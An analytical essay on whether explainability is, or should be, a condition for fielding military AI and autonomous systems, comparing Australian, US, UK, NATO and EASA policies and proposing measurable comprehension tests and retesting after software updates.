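The National Academies committee wrote its 2022 report on human-AI teams for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The report's research objectives are much more detailed than anything in the Australian priorities. They include finding out which information operators need before, during and after a mission, and how a display can show that a system is getting close to its limits.

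The committee was advising research funders, so its objectives are recommended research aims. They don't require the Air Force to fund anything or to keep a system out of service. A strict condition on deployment would also have been premature in 2022, because a regulator who required "sufficient transparency" would have had to say how much was sufficient, and the committee was asking for research to find out.

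The Pentagon's list of critical technology areas is much more general. In 2022, it had 14 headings, including the two most relevant to this subject, "trusted AI and autonomy" and "human-machine interfaces". In November 2025, officials cut the list to six headings and dropped both of these. The six are applied artificial intelligence, biomanufacturing, contested logistics, quantum and battlefield information dominance, scaled directed energy, and scaled hypersonics.

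Trusted AI most obviously fits under the new Applied AI heading, as does at least the software side of human-machine interfaces. However, the merged headings don't show which projects survived. A laboratory can keep studying how pilots read a display under almost any heading, and a programme called "trusted AI" can spend its whole budget on image recognition. Determining whether the Pentagon now does less research on explanation would require comparing projects and budgets from before and after November 2025.

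The change still matters for researchers seeking funding. The old list had a separate heading for research on how operators understand machines, but researchers in that field now have to argue that their work helps the armed forces apply AI. This is a good argument, because an operator who misunderstands a tool will use it badly. But they then have to compete with projects that promise a faster or more capable model and can demonstrate their results more easily.

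Australia and the United States have both removed "trusted" from a heading within a year. The similarity may be meaningful, but the changes differ. Australia kept autonomous systems as a priority in its strategy and still seeks trusted autonomy. The Pentagon merged the subject into a broader category as part of a general cut.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has approached the subject through concept papers, which are meant to shape how officers and planners think about future forces. The Ministry of Defence's 2018 concept note, *Human-Machine Teaming*, argued that military advantage would come from combining people and machines effectively. That argument makes the human part of the team central, but a concept note doesn't determine what the armed forces buy or may use.

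Officials were more emphatic by 2024, when the UK Ministry of Defence's *How do human machine teamed decision makers make decisions* described the growing use of human-machine teams in decision-making as "inevitable, necessary, and desirable". The paper argues that this is necessary because operational decisions depend on vast amounts of data, which arrive faster than people can take them in. It acknowledges significant risks as well as benefits, and sets out to examine the technical, practical and ethical understanding of these teams' decisions.

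"Inevitable", "necessary" and "desirable" are different claims, and a reader can accept one without the others. Data may well arrive too fast for an unaided officer, which makes some machine help necessary. But this doesn't show that a person and a machine will decide better together than the machine alone, or that the person will know when the machine's summary is wrong. The volume of data also limits explanations. If an officer needs a machine because there are 10,000 reports to read, the explanation has to pick out the few that the recommendation depends on, and the officer needs some way to check that those were the right ones.

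Calling the teams inevitable also affects whether people ask about explanation before or after deciding to adopt them. An official who regards adoption as settled will treat research on explanation as a way to make it go well, although the same research could produce a reason to wait if the decision were still open. The 2024 paper leaves room for concern about risk, but its opening argument doesn't make adoption depend on solving the problem of explanation.

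Current work at Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, is more concrete. Its triage trials study trust with the right kind of participants, military medics. However, they test similarity of priorities, not whether an explanation helps a medic spot a bad decision.

### How the priorities compare

The table sets the main documents side by side. The last column applies to explanation and trust, not to everything in each document.

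| Source | What it seeks on explanation or trust | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Defence Science and Technology Group, 2020 | AI that suits its explanations to the operator's cognitive load; trust through good performance and verification | Research aim |
| Australian Department of Defence, 2024 | Autonomous systems able to learn and explain courses of action | Research aim |
| Australian strategy, 2026, as quoted by Information Age | "Sophisticated and trusted autonomy" | Research aim |
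| National Academies, 2022 | Research on what information people need, and when | Recommended research aim |
| Pentagon technology list, 2025 | No separate heading for trusted AI or human-machine interfaces | Research aims under broader headings |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2024 | Better understanding of decisions made by human-machine teams | Concept, to inform thinking |
| Dstl, 2025 | Evidence on when medics delegate triage | Research under way |

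The last column contains no conditions of funding or use, partly because these documents are lists of research priorities. A ministry that wanted to forbid the use of unexplained systems would do so in a policy, a safety standard or a contract. The table therefore doesn't show whether Australia, the United States or Britain would let opaque systems into service.

### Is explanation a "prerequisite"?

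The word can mean that a team can't work well without explanation, or that the authorities won't allow a system into service without it. People who use the word often shift from one meaning to the other.

Operators can also calibrate their trust in machines through practice and good records, and explanations often fail to make decisions more accurate, so the claim that people need explanations to trust machines is too strong. Explanation seems close to essential for a new plan with no track record. But even then, a commander needs a reason that can be checked, and listing only the "ability to explain" as a priority doesn't guarantee one.

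These documents show that in 2024 Australia named the ability to explain courses of action as a focus for research on autonomous systems. They don't show that Australia requires such systems to explain themselves. Their strongest wording is the Australian scientists' statement that trust is critical to uptake, but the scientists thought people could also come to trust a machine by watching it perform well.

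Calling explanation a "priority" also slightly overstates its standing. It is one of six focus areas in the 2024 list, and it is not among the three criteria by which the department said it would choose between systems. An engineer with a fixed budget would reasonably conclude that a vehicle must survive without a link, at low cost and with few support staff, and that the ability to explain its behaviour is desirable but not essential.

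## What must be shown before such a system is fielded?

Unlike a list of research priorities, a weapons directive can keep a machine out of service. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, sets the American rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

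The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so the underwater survey vehicle could enter American service without meeting any of the directive's requirements. It is less clear whether software that recommends targets is covered. The directive applies to weapon systems that point out possible targets to an operator, but a separate program used by planners may not count as part of a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon would have to change its definitions to treat the whole software-run chain from sensor to strike as a weapon.

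### What the American directive requires

The directive requires designers to let a weapon's commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when it uses force. The glossary doesn't define "appropriate", and the directive doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, as War on the Rocks points out.

Explanation appears once, in a list of design features. Hardware and software must have appropriate technologies and data sources that are "explainable by relevant personnel". The word "by" means that people must be able to explain the technology, without requiring the weapon to generate explanations. A developer could therefore claim to have met the requirement if an engineer can describe how a missile classifier works, even if the crew sees only a symbol.

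The requirements for operators are more concrete. The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", show which actions belong to the operator and which to the system, and give feedback on the system's status. The armed services must also review their training periodically so that operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions. This amounts to requiring a good mental model, but the directive sets no threshold for how good it must be. The directive also counts "faulty human-machine interaction" as a possible cause of failure, so developers have to account for a crew misreading the system.

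Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review they verify seven things, including the interface, the training and the test results. Explanation is covered under the Pentagon's AI ethical principles rather than as a separate item. Those principles call for relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology". The officials could clearly refuse a weapon if trained operators can't understand its interface, but they would have a weaker case if it can't explain a particular engagement.

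One exemption from this review covers operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment and not people. A new version of Patriot would probably qualify. The rules on interfaces and testing would still apply, but the ordinary procurement process would have to enforce them. Given the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, this seems a poor place to relax scrutiny of how well operators understand the system.

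The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. Legislative text collected by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days, including the reason and expected duration.

### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, relaying a Washington Post report, says no new version had appeared by the end of that month. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version known from these accounts.

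According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the update must ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and that commanders at every level remain personally accountable. Neither aim guarantees that the unit understands the weapon, because a commander can be accountable for a weapon whose behaviour nobody in the unit can predict. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how he would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement.

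NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision to targeting doctrine, approved in April, that envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The same doctrine warns against excessive dependence on AI outputs without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*. The warning is sensible, but a person monitoring an action already under way has less time to question it than a person who has to start it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

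Checking may also be weaker in practice than the guidelines call for. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The division that helps teach the tenets had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts by February. The sample was small and included some early-stage projects, so it can't show how common these problems are. The tenets come from a memo, which doesn't have the force of a directive.

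### Australia, Britain and NATO

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) are broader than the American directive. They apply to all AI, armed or not, from research to decommissioning, so they would cover both the underwater vehicle and a targeting program. Their wider scope fills a gap in Australia's 2024 research priorities, which mentioned explanation only for autonomous systems.

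The policy requires AI to be "explainable", but defines this mainly as traceability. The function of the technology and the relationship between its inputs and outputs "must be traceable", and the technology must be able to "meaningfully accommodate human-machine interactions". A complete log that lets engineers rerun a decision would meet much of the traceability requirement, but an operator could still have no usable explanation during the mission.

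Australia is clearer about who is responsible. An identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, must document and accept the system's risks and limitations, choose how people will control it, and ensure that users have suitable training. The handover of accountability must also be documented when the system moves from procurement into service. This handover may be more useful than the principle for the operator's mental model, because somebody must write down that the crack detector fails in murky water.

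Britain's equivalent is Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI. It requires that the relevant people have an appropriate understanding of an AI system and its outputs, and that designers build in ways for them to gain it. NATO's principles of responsible use, which its members adopted in 2021, also call for AI to be appropriately understandable and transparent. These principles are political commitments, and it is up to each country to turn them into rules.

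| Policy | Who must comply | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | The whole department, for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Three senior officials, or the ordinary procurement process for exempt weapons |
| Australia's policy settings | The department, armed forces and submarine agency, for all AI | The Accountable Officer; the Defence AI Centre develops ways to monitor compliance; Parliament and auditors oversee the department |
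| Britain's JSP 936 | The ministry and armed forces, for AI across defence | Senior officers responsible for AI in each major defence organisation, with the riskiest projects going higher |
| NATO's principles | Member countries, by commitment | Mainly the countries themselves |

No treaty fills the gaps. In September, American and Russian diplomats removed requirements for "predictable" and "reliable" operation from a draft UN text on autonomous weapons, according to anonymous sources in a report relayed by RTVI. They also removed a provision for people to check targets chosen by AI. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that the November conference in Geneva ended without binding rules and gave countries two more years to make proposals, which could be optional.

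### Levels of automation in civil aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives developers more detailed guidance. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning ties the objectives for explanation to the work the machine does:

- At Level 1, the system assists a person. It may only improve what the person perceives (1A), or it may support a decision (1B), for example by ranking airports for a diversion.
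- At Level 2, the person and the system work as a team. In cooperation (2A), the system carries out tasks allocated to it in support of the person's goal. In collaboration (2B), both work on a problem together and have to share an understanding of the situation.
- Level 3 covers advanced automation, in which the system has more independence. The 2024 guidance does not extend to it.

For Level 1A, the existing rules for cockpit interfaces cover most of what must be shown. From Level 1B upwards, a developer must also establish which outputs need an explanation, how much detail the user needs, and when the explanation should arrive given the urgency, and must check that the explanation is valid.

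Defence could benefit from copying this approach because it starts with a particular user and task. A pilot choosing an airport needs reasons before deciding, whereas a pilot avoiding a collision may need only an instruction. However, EASA's objectives are guidance and don't set a universal comprehension score. A cockpit also has a trained crew, established procedures and no enemy trying to deceive the software.

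### Turning "explainable" into a test

A contract that says "the vehicle shall be explainable" gives an inspector nothing to measure. Suppose a navy is buying the underwater vehicle and wants operators to understand its changes of route. It could write the requirement like this:

| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| User | A qualified operator supervising three vehicles, without help from an engineer |
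| Question | Why did the vehicle leave its route, and what will it do next? |
| Time allowed | 60 seconds from the alert, over a link of normal speed |
| Comprehension score | Both answers correct in at least 90 percent of cases, shown with 95 percent confidence |
| Faithfulness check | When engineers remove the stated cause and rerun the decision, the choice changes in at least 95 of 100 logged cases; they must account for the rest |

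The figures are illustrative, and the navy would have to set its own based on how much harm a misunderstanding could cause. The navy would also need a separate version for accident investigators, who might have a week and a full log but would ask harder questions.

Good comprehension doesn't ensure good decisions. An operator can correctly report that the vehicle turned because of a strong current and still fail to notice that the current sensor is broken. The test should therefore include faulty plans, with separate limits on over-reliance and under-reliance. For example, operators might have to reject at least 90 percent of the bad plans and accept at least 95 percent of the good ones. Such limits would make calibrated trust close to a condition of use, measured by operators' decisions rather than by a questionnaire.

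### Why 56 out of 60 isn't enough

Suppose the navy also requires operators to predict the vehicle's next manoeuvre correctly 90 percent of the time. In 60 trials they get 56 right, or 93.3 percent, and the manufacturer claims to have met the requirement.

To check the claim, suppose that the operators' true success rate is exactly 90 percent, so each prediction has a 0.1 chance of being wrong. Let *X* be the number of errors in 60 independent trials. The chance of four or fewer is

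P(X ≤ 4) = Σ C(60, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁶⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 4, which is about 0.27

C(60, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 60 trials go wrong. Operators who just reach 90 percent would get a result this good more than a quarter of the time, and slightly worse operators would often get one too.

A confidence bound gives a figure for the contract. The 95 percent lower bound is about 85.4 percent, the success rate at which a result of 56 or better would occur only 5 percent of the time. The trial is good evidence that operators predict correctly at least 85 percent of the time, but it hasn't demonstrated 90 percent.

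With 60 trials, they would need 59 correct, because 58 gives a lower bound of only 89.9 percent. With 300 trials, 280 correct would be enough. The score is the same 93.3 percent, but the larger sample moves the lower bound just above 90 percent.

A larger test is also fairer to the manufacturer. If operators' true success rate were 95 percent, they would have only about a one in five chance of getting at least 59 of 60 trials right, but about a 19 in 20 chance of passing a 300-trial test.

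These calculations assume that every prediction is independent, but one operator's misunderstanding can cause several errors. If six operators make ten predictions each, and each operator's answers have a modest correlation of 0.1, the 60 predictions carry about as much information as 60 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or 32, independent ones. Testing more operators is therefore better than asking the same few people more questions.

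The average can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 48 of the 60 manoeuvres were routine, 12 were unusual, and all four errors were among the unusual ones. The operators would have predicted every routine manoeuvre but only 8 of the 12 unusual ones, which might look like faults. The navy should set a separate pass mark for unusual manoeuvres and test enough of them to show whether operators meet it.

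The choice of operators also matters. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study sponsored by US Army Futures Command, examines the difficulties the Army might face in pairing soldiers with AI for particular combat tasks. It notes that soldiers in the best small units can recognise each other's silhouette and gait in the dark, and that the best staffs learn their commander's style and needs over time. RAND expects the Army to draw on civilian parallels but to have to adapt them substantially to military settings.

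This is a good reason to test the vehicle with ordinary crews who have had the normal amount of training. The manufacturer's operators may have worked with it for years and would predict its behaviour better than ordinary crews could, while people new to it would predict it worse. If crews rotate often, the test should also include a handover, since the incoming operator hasn't seen what the vehicle did earlier in the day.

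### What to retest after a software update

The U.S. Department of Defense directive requires tests of changes made after a weapon's initial operational tests to ensure that they haven't degraded critical safety features. The Pentagon's chief operational tester also directs separate tests of each new or revised operating state. Changes to the "state transition matrix", which records how the system can move from one state to another, may require retesting the whole system. The weapon needs another senior review if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved.

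These rules concentrate on the machine. They don't explicitly require anyone to check that operators can still predict it, although the services must periodically review training. An update can make a system more accurate and still make the team worse, so the operators need retesting too. For the underwater vehicle, the tests might look like this:

| Update | Test the vehicle | Test the operators |
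|---|---|---|
| Surfaces at 15 metres of position error instead of 20 | Behaviour near the new limit | Can they predict surfacing between 15 and 20 metres? |
| Can now hover and wait for orders | Hovering, and every way into and out of it | Can they tell hovering from a fault, and end it? |
| New crack detector | Accuracy in clear and murky water | Do they know which images to check? |
| Bug fix with no intended change in behaviour | Safety features, and a replay of old missions | Nothing, if the replay shows no change |

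To keep the work manageable, engineers can run both versions of the software on 500 situations logged in old missions and find, say, 20 in which the versions choose differently. Operators then need testing mainly on those 20, plus a few unchanged cases to check that they haven't started expecting differences everywhere. Replay can miss a change that appears only in a situation the vehicle has never met, so it doesn't replace new tests.

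A US software instruction that took effect in September 2026 requires people to review AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. It also requires developers to record the models and versions they used, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports. These records make it easier to find out which change surprised an operator.

A counter-drone memo signed the same month bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change creates new risk". ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that officials will issue interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Avoiding duplicate reviews makes sense when drones are attacking people. But a reviewer who looks only at hardware and code could treat a change in warning symbols as immaterial, even though a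 crew trained on the old symbols might fire at the wrong aircraft. Any change that makes trained operators' predictions less accurate should count as material.

The pressure to test quickly will probably grow. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the project, the Pentagon's plan for an autonomous warfare command, includes a new procurement process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. A Senate proposal would give a similar command its own operational test authority. Testers inside the command would know its missions well, but they would work for the organisation that wants the machines.

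### Should regulators test reliability and forget explanations?

Someone in the path of a weapon cares whether it hits the right target, not whether it can explain its reasoning. If a system performs well in thousands of realistic trials, demanding explanations as well could delay a safer machine for little benefit. Explanations often fail to improve decisions and can make wrong advice more persuasive.

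A strict requirement for explanations could also exclude useful technology. Krause (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, notes that some machine learning models are so opaque that even their designers can't explain a particular decision. A navy that insisted on a full explanation might have to choose a less accurate vehicle with simpler software. If a defensive weapon had only seconds to act, nobody would have time to read the explanation.

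This argument is strong where the tests resemble the missions, but tests can't cover every situation. Suppose the vehicle's behaviour depends on ten conditions, such as current, visibility and battery level, and each has four possible values. That makes 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At one minute each, one simulator would need about two years to run them all once. A thousand simulators would finish in less than a day, but they would still test only the ten conditions the engineers had thought of.

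Uber's designers, who overlooked pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, might well have left such pedestrians out of the test scenarios too. A weapon also faces an enemy who looks for situations the testers missed. The directive requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries", but the adversary can keep adapting after the tests end.

Explanations help with this problem when they reveal a rule that extends beyond the cases tested. If an engineer learns that a classifier treats the lack of an IFF reply as evidence of a hostile missile, the engineer can ask what happens when a friendly aircraft's transmitter breaks, even if no test included that failure. But explanations can't replace testing, because a faithful explanation of one decision doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour in the next, and an opaque model may not yield any rule that a person can use.

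Limits on what the machine may do offer some protection when both fail. The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within time, area and other limits consistent with the operator's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Testers can check that the weapon stops at a boundary without understanding how it chooses its targets, but a boundary doesn't keep it from attacking the wrong target inside that boundary.

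The argument for requiring an explanation during the mission is therefore strongest when safety depends on an operator catching the system's mistakes. If the developer's safety case assumes an operator will reject a bad route, the developer should have to show that operators can recognise one in the time available. If nobody could realistically intervene, the developer can't count the operator as a safeguard, and the machine has to meet a higher standard of reliability within tighter limits. In either case, engineers and investigators need a log they can rerun, because the first failure in service may come from a situation no one tested.
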